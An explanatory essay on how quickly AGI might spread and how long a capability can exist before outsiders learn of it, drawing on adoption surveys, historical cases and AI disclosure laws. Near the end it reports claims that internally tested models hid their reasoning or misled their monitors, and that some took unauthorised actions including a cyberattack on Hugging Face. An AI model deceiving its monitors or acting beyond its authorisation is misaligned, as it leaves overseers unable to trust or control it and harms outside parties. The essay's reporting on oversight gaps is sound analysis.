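Better technology would do the least to remove delays caused by law. An AGI could prepare an application to a medical regulator in hours, but officials would still have to decide on it. If the law requires a licensed doctor to sign a prescription, only a change in the law can remove that step. AI Futures Project suggests that AI developers could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. If they could, the rules would offer little protection when people most needed it. Rules can also miss informal use. Approval requirements for medical devices,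 for example, didn't stop doctors from consulting ChatGPT.

Physical work would also hold AGI back. AI Futures Project concedes more barriers in industry, where companies would have to build robots and refit factories, though it expects AI to help overcome them. Patel thinks robotics is mostly a problem of algorithms, because people can quickly learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control. An AGI that learned as well as people do could therefore make much better use of existing robots. But replacing most manual workers would still require manufacturing millions more robots and finding the materials and power for them.

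### Where competition would shorten the delay

Competition would shorten the delays that companies choose. An accountancy firm could decide to keep its staff and its old methods, but it would lose clients if rivals did the same work at half the price. Its managers would have less time to argue about a new structure or wait for more evidence. Some companies would adopt AGI before it had proved reliable, because the rewards of being early can outweigh the damage from an embarrassing failure. X's handling of Grok suggests that such a failure can do a company little harm.

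Competition puts much less pressure on a rule that binds every competitor. A hospital that waits for a regulator's approval doesn't lose patients to its neighbours if they have to wait too. Pressure could come from abroad instead. If one country let AGI practise medicine and its patients did well, voters elsewhere might ask why they still had to wait for an appointment. Governments might also relax their rules before seeing any results, for fear of falling behind.

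Public bodies with no rivals could take the longest to adopt AGI. Taxpayers can't switch to a faster tax office, and a court that refuses to use AGI keeps all of its cases. AI Futures Project mentions government archives that have still not moved to computers, though it doubts that such slow adopters matter much to a technology's overall effect.

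## How far AI has spread by late 2026

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. By mid-2026, nearly half of American workers used it for their jobs, but it assisted only about 6% of all working hours. People can therefore argue that AI spreads quickly or slowly, depending on which figure they quote.

### Three measures of use

The most detailed American figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 people aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming added questions about AI in 2024 for their paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*. They define generative AI, name products such as ChatGPT and ask workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The wording follows a question about computers first used in a government survey in 1984, so the adoption of the two technologies can be compared.

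More than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2025, according to *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026). The share who have ever tried it is probably higher, because survey respondents are asked whether they use it, and someone who tried it once and stopped can truthfully say no.

Regular use is less common. In the second quarter of 2026, 45% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs (Esposito and Zhang, *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, 2026), and 39% had done so in the past week (FRED Blog, *Does generative AI save time at work?*). Far fewer use it every day, with the share at 12% in November 2025 (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026). Similarly, a Gallup poll in February 2026 found that 50% of employees used AI at work but only 13% used it daily (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*,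 2026).

The share of work done with AI is the smallest of the three measures. Workers used generative AI in 4.1% of working hours in late 2024 and 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. Most of this growth came from new users. The share of hours rose by 54%, while the share of workers who used AI in a given week rose by 39% over roughly the same period, so the average user's hours with AI rose by only about 10%.

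These hours leave out AI that runs without anyone watching. Companies can connect their own software directly to a model. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of such business use of Anthropic's Claude models consisted of handing over tasks, compared with about half of use on the company's chat site. A survey of workers would miss most of that activity.

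### Why the figures for firms disagree

Estimates of the share of firms using AI run from 24% to nearly 90%. The lowest comes from the Census Bureau, which sends a survey to 200,000 American businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". About 10% said yes that October. The bureau then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share immediately rose to 17%. Few firms can have started using AI in those weeks, so most of the increase must come from the new wording.

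The old question was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A factory that used ChatGPT only in its offices could therefore answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Allen found that when the question changed, reported use rose by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services such as law and accountancy, where office work is the product.

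Under the new wording, the share reached 24% by October 2026. Comparisons may soon become harder again, because the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October, after an executive order changed the government's name for AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

Other estimates define AI adoption by firms differently. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which Allen also discusses, asks senior executives and gives more weight to firms with more employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The payments company Ramp measures adoption by what businesses buy. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) presents Ramp's figure as a share of all businesses, but Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*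 that it covers only those in Ramp's payment records. Benaich also describes a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

| Estimate | Whose use it measures | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | American firms with employees, each counting equally | Any business function in the past two weeks | 24% |
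| Ramp, September 2026 | American businesses in Ramp's records | Paying for an AI product that month | 56% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms in four countries | Executives report active use | 69% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | American firms, weighted by employees | Executives report use | 78% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Employers of 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

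Allen thinks the most important difference between surveys is whether they count firms or workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms, but firms with 250 or more employ 56% of workers. These large firms are also the most likely to use AI. By October 2026 about 41% of them used it, compared with 21 to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees.

Weighting the rate for each size of firm by its share of employment gives about 34%, ten points above the Census Bureau's 24% but far below 78%. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the largest size group combines firms of 300 people with firms of 300,000, and the biggest firms may use AI more. Executives may also overstate their use to appear efficient, a possibility Allen raises, or know of uses that the person filling in the Census form does not. About a tenth of respondents to the Census survey say they don't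 know whether their business uses AI.

The Census figure is the best estimate of how many firms use AI, because its sample resembles the population of firms. But it is a poor guide to how many people work with AI, because it counts a family shop the same as a national bank.

### The choice of year zero

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the spread of generative AI, personal computers and the internet, counting from the launch of each technology's first mass-market product. Two years after ChatGPT's launch in 2022, 39% of working-age adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached 20% three years after the IBM PC's launch in 1981, and the internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

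AI's lead over computers came from use outside work, where AI had reached 34% and computers 5%. At work the two were almost level, with AI at 27% after two years and computers at 25% after three. The 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises its estimate of the share of all adults using AI in late 2024 from 39% to 45%, and concludes that AI spread faster than the PC at work too.

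Price probably explains much of the difference. PCs were expensive, and the internet required a modem and a subscription, but anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. As Bick and colleagues note, equal adoption therefore doesn't mean equal benefit. Someone may open a free website only out of curiosity, but anyone who paid for a computer in 1984 must have expected a lot from it.

The starting dates are debatable. The economists chose them partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology had its first mass-market product. They acknowledge that three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and that counting from then would make the PC's spread look slower.

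Esposito and Zhang count the PC from 1977 because they start with the first usable product rather than the first to reach a mass market. They count electricity from 1896, when a transmission line from Niagara Falls opened, the internet from 1995, and generative AI from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text but that few people outside research used. They find that 39 to 45% of adults used generative AI by years five and six. The internet reached that share of households at year five, the PC at year 22 and electric service at year 26.

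That comparison mixes people with households, and a household counts if any member has a computer. The figures for work are more comparable. The table shows how long AI and the PC took to reach about 45% of American workers, measured from three starting points. AI was at 45% in the second quarter of 2026, and computers were at 46% in 1993.

| Starting point | Generative AI | Personal computer |
|---|---|---|
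| Scientific or technical breakthrough | 13½ years from AlexNet, an image-recognition program (2012) | 22 years from the microprocessor (1971) |
| First usable product | 7 years from GPT-2 (2019) | 16 years from the first popular home computers (1977) |
| Mass-market product | 3½ years from ChatGPT (2022) | 12 years from the IBM PC (1981) |

AI has spread faster than the PC from every starting date, though its lead shrinks from more than threefold to less than twofold as the starting date moves earlier. The comparison with the internet depends more on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang count from the release of GPT-2 and find that AI at year seven had reached about the level of the internet at the same age, in 2001, when 42% of workers used the internet for their jobs. But the opening of the internet to commerce looks more like the launch of ChatGPT than the release of GPT-2. AI reached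 45% of workers three and a half years after ChatGPT launched, while the internet had reached only 26% after five years.

Electricity spread more slowly, and counting from the opening of the Niagara line makes it look faster than it was. Electric motors provided a tenth of factory power eight years after the line opened, but about 21 years after the first factory motors, which date from about 1883.

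### Countries and tasks

Anthropic's researchers compared countries by dividing each one's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In August 2025 Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Claude use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

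Appel and colleagues found that AI use rises with national income, as use of earlier technologies did. Use also varies widely within rich countries. Washington, DC, had the highest use per person in the United States, closely followed by Utah, and both were ahead of California. These figures cover only one company's chatbot, so they could be inaccurate for countries where people prefer a rival.

Coding and related computer work made up 36% of conversations with Claude worldwide and more than half in India. This share probably overstates how much of all AI use is coding, because Claude is popular with programmers. It is also hard to identify a person's job from a conversation. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared their own survey with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The four sources agreed only weakly about which tasks people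 use AI for. For example, OpenAI's researchers classed more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, but only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations that list editing as a separate task, since most people edit as part of other work, such as writing a report or a contract.

The survey avoided this problem by asking workers directly. It showed each person the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. Bick and colleagues call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but the share exceeded 70% in only one occupation in six, and it did not exceed 70% for any task. Even people doing nearly the same work often differed in whether they used AI.

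Managers and people in business, finance and computing used AI most. Clerical workers used it less than researchers had predicted from the nature of clerical work, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. People who already used AI for one task were more likely to use it for others, which suggests that people will use it for more tasks as they gain experience.

### Software and medicine

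Programmers have adopted AI especially widely. According to HatchWorks, an AI consultancy, a Google survey found in September 2025 that 90% of software developers used AI in their work, but only 24% had a high degree of trust in the code it wrote. They can use it without trusting it much because they can run the code, see whether it works and undo it if it doesn't.

In early autumn 2026, 27.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Medicine doesn't appear to lag by this measure, but the Census question covers any business function, so a clinic that uses AI to write appointment letters counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose cancer.

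AI is much less common in patient care itself. The survey of tasks found the lowest use in personal services and in work involving physical activity or direct contact with people. Bick and colleagues suggest that responsibility and liability may limit AI use where care or safety is at stake. A programmer can start using a new model the day it comes out, but approval and integration can add years before a hospital uses one for treatment.

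### The productivity J-curve

Even if nearly half of workers use AI, the effect may not yet appear in productivity statistics. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that a new general-purpose technology can make measured productivity fall before it rises. They called this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph.

It arises from what statisticians count as investment. When a company buys a machine, statisticians record the machine as part of the economy's output. When the company's staff spend a year reorganising its work, statisticians count their hours but mostly leave out what they produced, such as better procedures, cleaner data and new skills. Output per worker then appears to fall.

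Suppose each of a company's 100 workers produces one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and redesign the company around AI. In the third year, the ten return to their old jobs, and everyone produces 20% more.

| Year | Workers serving customers | Workers on the redesign | Measured output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
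| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 120 | 1.20 |

Measured output per worker falls 10% and then rises 33%. If statisticians valued the redesign at its cost of ten units a year, output per worker would stay at 1.00 for two years and then rise to 1.20. The statistics therefore make the technology look harmful at first and later overstate how quickly it raises output per worker.

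This dip in the J-curve comes from the less visible work inside the companies that use AI. Spending on data centres does not cause it, because the statistics count buildings and computers as investment. Appel and colleagues think many businesses will have to reorganise their data before a model can find the information it needs for complex work, and the statistics miss this kind of spending.

The J-curve can also be used to explain away disappointing results, because productivity could be flat whether companies were busy reorganising or AI were of little use to them. Evidence of reorganisation would help to settle which is true, but so far there isn't much. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that traditional companies often changed little about how they were organised, even when individual workers became more productive. This suggests that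 many companies haven't yet reached the part of the curve where reorganising holds productivity down.

### Productivity and jobs so far

AI helps with many individual tasks. The same review found productivity gains of 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in experiments at real workplaces. More than 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, so the gains may be smaller for harder work.

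The gains across the whole economy are much smaller, mainly because people use AI for little of their work. In the second quarter of 2026, workers reported using AI in 6.3% of their working hours and saving time equal to 2.2% of all working hours. At those rates, work that takes 6.3 hours with AI would have taken 8.5 hours without it, a productivity gain of about 35%. That is within the range from the controlled trials, although workers may overestimate the time they save.

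Nine out of ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while their employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

The Census Bureau's survey found the same for jobs. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI, slightly more reported an effect.

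Averages like these could hide losses among particular groups. Esposito and Zhang describe a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Revelio Labs, a company that analyses online career profiles, repeated the comparison and found a gap of 20% by August 2026. By contrast, Danish records rule out an effect of more than 2% on pay or hours two years after workers adopted AI.

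Esposito and Zhang compared 72 American industries up to March 2026 and found that those more exposed to language models had not clearly lost more jobs. In their economic model, a sudden improvement in AI would have immediately cut paid hours by 4.6%, which the employment figures rule out. The same improvement spread over seven years would cut hours by at most 0.2%, too little to distinguish from no effect. The data are good evidence against a sudden shock to employment, but they can't show whether a gradual decline has begun.

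### From current AI to AGI

Generative AI reached people quickly because they already had phones, computers and internet connections, and because the basic versions were free. An AGI released in the same way would have the same advantages, so access is unlikely to delay its spread for long.

How quickly people would come to rely on AGI is harder to estimate, because all of these figures concern systems that fall short of it. Patel attributes limited use to what the models can't do, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how slowly people and organisations change. The survey of tasks gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because in most tasks some workers use the models and many don't. Workers doing the same task can mostly use the same models, so they should largely agree on whether to use them if the models' limits were the whole explanation.

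But people are also most likely to disagree about whether a tool is worth using when its benefits are modest, because small differences in skill or patience can then decide the matter. Someone who saves ten minutes on a report by using AI may reasonably not bother. If AGI could write the report by itself at a tenth of the cost, the employer would probably make the decision instead of the worker, and would have much more to gain.

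## How long a capability can exist before outsiders know

Surveys of AI use cover only the models that people know about. A developer may already have a better one, and the disclosure lag is the time until anyone outside finds out. It can be long for several reasons:

- The developer keeps the capability secret, as the American government did with the atomic bomb.
- The news gets out but people don't believe it, which is what happened to the Wright brothers.
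- Anyone who looks can find the capability, but few people see what it can do. Language models were in this position before ChatGPT.

### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, and by February 1939 physicists everywhere could read about it. Several saw that this process, nuclear fission, might make a bomb possible. In August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt of that possibility.

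The basic science was therefore public, but the work of turning it into a weapon was secret. American physicists began to hold back their papers on fission in 1940, and the army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. It tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the army told local newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a bomb on Hiroshima, and the White House announced that it was an atomic bomb.

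A working bomb existed for only three weeks before the world learned of it. Outsiders still had no time to prepare, because the government had also hidden the three years of work that led up to the test. Following that work would have given them years of warning, even if the army had kept the test itself secret.

Some outsiders found out much earlier than others. Harry Truman spent nearly three months as vice president without learning what the Manhattan Project was for, and he got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after becoming president. A few leaders of Congress learned about the bomb in 1944 because the project needed money, but most members voted for the funds without knowing their purpose. Joseph Stalin knew more than nearly all of them because he had spies inside the project. The secrecy itself also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who wrote to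 Stalin in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

### The Wright brothers

Orville and Wilbur Wright first flew a powered aeroplane on 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina. Their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds. The *New York Times* did not mention them until 1906, according to *When You Change the World and No One Notices*, an article on the blog of the investment firm Collaborative Fund. It quotes the historian Frederick Lewis Allen, who wrote that most people who saw the brothers flying around Dayton, Ohio, in 1905 assumed it was a trick. Newspapers did not send experienced reporters to watch until May 1908, nearly four and a half years after the first flight. Editors finally believed those reporters' accounts.

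Disbelief explains only part of this delay. The brothers invited reporters to watch in May 1904, but the aeroplane barely left the ground and the press lost interest. By October 1905 they could fly 24 miles. They then stopped flying for two and a half years because they feared that rivals would copy the design before the brothers found a buyer, so doubters had no flights to watch.

Amos Root, who sold beekeeping supplies, watched Wilbur Wright fly a full circle in September 1904 and published an accurate account in his beekeeping magazine the following January. Hardly anyone noticed. Inventors had been announcing flying machines for decades, and a true report from an unlikely source may not end the disclosure lag for most people, especially if they have heard many false ones.

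### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. The model could turn a headline into a short news article that people could barely distinguish from one by a journalist. Software developers could apply for access from June 2020, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. Yet most people first noticed language models after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had a million users within five days.

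GPT-3 was hard to appreciate because it continued a text instead of answering a question. Someone who typed in a question might get back a list of similar questions. To get an answer, users had to write the beginning of a document in which an answer would naturally come next. ChatGPT let them ask questions directly, for free, in an ordinary chat window.

The two launches were 30 months apart, but OpenAI was improving its models during that time. In January 2022, it made models trained to follow instructions the default for its customers. Those models could do much of what ChatGPT later did, so ten months is a better estimate of how long the capability was available but widely overlooked.

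Even specialists can miss what is already on sale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, looked at cases where researchers used one model although its developer already offered a stronger one from about the same time. The median gap between the two was 12.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. A few pairs dominate the sample, such as GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, so the gap is partly due to researchers often choosing the cheaper model, but their readers still get an outdated idea of what AI can do.

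### Poor first versions

People often get some warning of a new technology because the first version works badly. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts describes this pattern in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022). The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message of a few dozen words and failed after three weeks. The first equipment for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient.

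Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors reach a milestone sooner if they neglect everything else. The crew that flew a First World War bomber across the Atlantic in 1919 needed range, and it didn't matter that the aircraft could no longer carry bombs. A practical version takes longer because it has to meet many requirements at once.

The clearest exception Korzekwa knows of is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, and suitable uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Without those pressures, he thinks they would probably have first built a crude device that demonstrated the principle but was useless as a weapon.

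A developer can also make a poor first version and show people only a later one. How much this hides depends on how fast the technology is improving. If performance doubles every *d* months and the developer waits *D* months, the version that outsiders first see is better than the original by a factor of:

2^(*D*/*d*)

Korzekwa reports that the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. During a nine-month delay in disclosure, intensity would have increased by about 5% at the earlier pace and by a factor of 2.8 at the later one. Korzekwa finds that progress often speeds up just after a breakthrough, so a delay of the same length often conceals far more at that point.

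He expects important new AI capabilities to appear first in systems that generally perform poorly. He adds that a government spending billions of dollars might produce a first version that is already a major global risk. AI companies now spend that much. But he warns that these patterns are impressions from a sample chosen partly for its dramatic cases, and he sees about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

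So far, the public has seen many poor versions of AI. GPT-3 made frequent mistakes, and anyone who followed its successors could see them improve. The public will keep getting this kind of warning only if developers keep releasing models as they develop them.

### Why a developer might keep AGI secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed in 2025 that a leading AI capability typically exists for three to nine months before it is publicly announced. The estimate comes from the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, and he doesn't explain how he arrived at it. He expects AI companies to become more secretive, and predicts that their leaders will try to wait longer before announcing AGI, while they use it to automate their research and build more powerful systems.

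Kokotajlo gives several reasons for secrecy. Leaders would fear a public backlash and worry that competitors would race harder to catch up. Privately, they might also fear being shut down. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut its funding.

Kokotajlo does expect them to tell the White House. A president who first heard about AGI from a whistleblower might stop the project, while one who had already approved it would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying, as the Soviet Union did. In his scenario, secrecy would mainly keep the information from the public, legislators and independent scientists, who could otherwise look for mistakes.

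Some researchers at AI companies also expect developers to keep more of their models private. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen thought that developers would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves or governments. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on models able to speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the circumstances.

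The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competition, since selling such a model would help a company's rivals do research. Ten interviewees mentioned the shortage of computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case the company would earn more by using the model than by renting it out. Others pointed out that rivals can train their own models on a released model's answers, a technique called distillation.

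Another ten interviewees mentioned the need for money as a reason for release. A startup founder argued that secrecy is less likely than people think, because AI companies have to raise billions of dollars a year and show investors growing revenue. That is a strong reason for a company to sell something, but it can sell a weaker model and keep the best one for itself. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, so these proportions may not represent AI researchers in general.

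A company that kept such a model to itself could in principle go through an intelligence explosion in private, with AI repeatedly designing better AI, faster each time. Outsiders could see the company's products improving at the usual pace while its internal models moved far ahead. The next release might then look like a sudden jump, even if progress inside the company had been smooth.

### Testing the estimate of three to nine months

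Few AI models have known dates for both the end of training and disclosure. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it announced the model on 14 March 2023. It spent six months of that time on safety research and testing. Some outsiders knew about the model before the announcement, including Bill Gates, who saw a demonstration in September 2022. Microsoft built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023 but confirmed this only in March, so many people used the model before they knew it existed.

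The next case with clear dates is Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026 and described the model publicly in its *System Card* (Anthropic 2026) on 7 April. The company decided against general release and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find the flaws first. By late June it had trained a successor, which it released in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to their system card (Anthropic 2026).

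Anthropic disclosed another model, which it calls Model 2, in a risk report on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report describes heavy internal use of the model for coding and generating data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report covers events only up to 15 July, so Model 2 must have existed for at least a month before outsiders heard of it.

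| Model | In existence by | Disclosed | Time between | Who could use it at disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | 14 March 2023 | 7 months | Paying subscribers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, first internal use | 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks | Selected partners |
| Model 2 | 15 July 2026, end of the period covered | 14 August 2026 | At least 1 month | Anthropic's staff |

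The delay before outsiders learned what GPT-4 could do fits Kokotajlo's estimate. For Mythos Preview, the delay was about six weeks, roughly half his minimum. Six weeks is a slight underestimate, because the model must have been able to do much of this before Anthropic cleared it for internal use. The true delay for Model 2 could be much longer than a month.

These few cases suggest that developers often disclose a new capability within one to nine months. But they can't rule out longer lags, because a model that a company has kept secret for two years would not be in the table. The averages for 4G networks have the same weakness, since the slowest cases are still missing from the data.

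Developers have also begun to disclose models before releasing them. In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that two weeks later the company announced a broad release was coming soon, with the strongest of its hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. The public therefore heard about Astra's risks before most people could use it.

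### Models that outsiders can't examine

By late 2026 the public knew that the leading companies had stronger models than the ones they sold, but knew little else about those models. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

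Outsiders could see some of what the models had done. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model. The proof shows that the model is extraordinarily good at mathematics, but not how often it fails, how much it costs to run or what else it can do.

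Sources told Mills that some internal models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. These claims are the most worrying and the hardest to check, because an outside researcher would need access to the models to find out how often this happens. "Far more powerful" is also vague, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Anthropic's spokesperson did agree that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back.

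Mythos Preview was also unavailable to the public, but outsiders could assess it more easily. Anthropic let outside groups, including government organisations, test it for dangerous abilities, and published detailed results. Software maintainers who used the model could begin repairing flaws. People who know only that a stronger model exists can ask for more information, but they can't tell which flaws to repair.

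Meanwhile, the company that has the model can use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a guide by the research organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will be deployed first inside the companies that develop them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff estimated Mythos Preview had made them four times as productive on average. If that estimate is roughly right, a model can speed up AI development before the public hears about it.

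### What shortens the lag

Employees are the most obvious source of news. Mills's article relied on them, and others have spoken openly after leaving. In September 2026 Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). But an insider without evidence to show may be ignored, as Amos Root was. The public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI, so a true one could be mistaken for advertising.

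Outsiders can also learn of a capability from what a model does. Fortune reports that models Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unauthorised actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Such an attack reveals a capability even if the developer did not want to disclose it, but only after the damage has begun.

Outsiders can estimate how much computing capacity a company has, because a large data centre is visible from space and can use as much electricity as a city. But they can't see whether the company is using that capacity to answer customers' questions or to develop a new model. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish the share of their internal computing that goes to internal models. Outsiders could take a sharp rise as a warning that AI was taking over more of the research, though it could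 also prompt competitors to speed up.

Rivals sometimes reveal what a capability looks like before the first developer does. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) discusses R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 free to download in January 2025, which put such abilities beyond the control of any American company. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, opened it to users online the same day and let people download it 11 days later.

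If the leading company is six months ahead of a rival that releases everything immediately, the public will learn that a capability is possible within about six months of the leader developing it, however secretive the leader is. This limit holds only while the lead stays the same. If the leader uses its models to speed up its own research, the rival falls further behind and the public waits longer.

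### Laws on internal use

A legal duty to report could shorten the lag more reliably than leaks. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. If a new danger were equally likely to appear at any point in the quarter and the developer assessed it at once, officials would learn of it after six weeks on average and three months at most.

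The public might not learn anything, because the law exempts the summaries, which developers submit confidentially, from public records requests, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people with suitable responsibility inside the company, but not to newspapers.

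Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared this law with three others as they stood in January 2026.

| Law | Does it cover internal use? | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Apparently, except for systems built and used only for scientific research | A detailed report when a model goes on the market, but mainly a general safety framework for an internal one |
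| California's SB 53 | Yes | Confidential risk summaries, and reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, within the state | Confidential risk summaries, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, but with no means of enforcement until outside release | Code, data and the model itself on request |

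Under all four, officials depend heavily on what the company tells them. The federal bill would let officials ask for almost anything, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

Charnock and colleagues add that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal models a developer must disclose or publish. They suggest a list that includes scores on tests of AI research, how long models work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would update the test scores after each major improvement or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Regulators and trusted auditors would receive the sensitive details, and the public would get a summary. This could end the disclosure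 lag for a few officials without revealing the company's methods to rivals, but the public would have to rely on those officials to respond.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders, even policymakers, so far have limited knowledge of how companies develop and use advanced models, particularly those they deploy only internally.

### What lengthens the lag

Secrets are harder to keep when more people know them. Suppose each person who understands a secret has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any month, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that it stays secret for *m* months is:

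0.999^(*n* × *m*)

A secret's chance of lasting depends heavily on how many people know it. Assuming an invented leak rate, a secret known to 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of lasting one month and almost no chance of lasting nine. If 30 people know it, it has a 76% chance of lasting nine months. The calculation leaves out the possibility that one leak prompts another.

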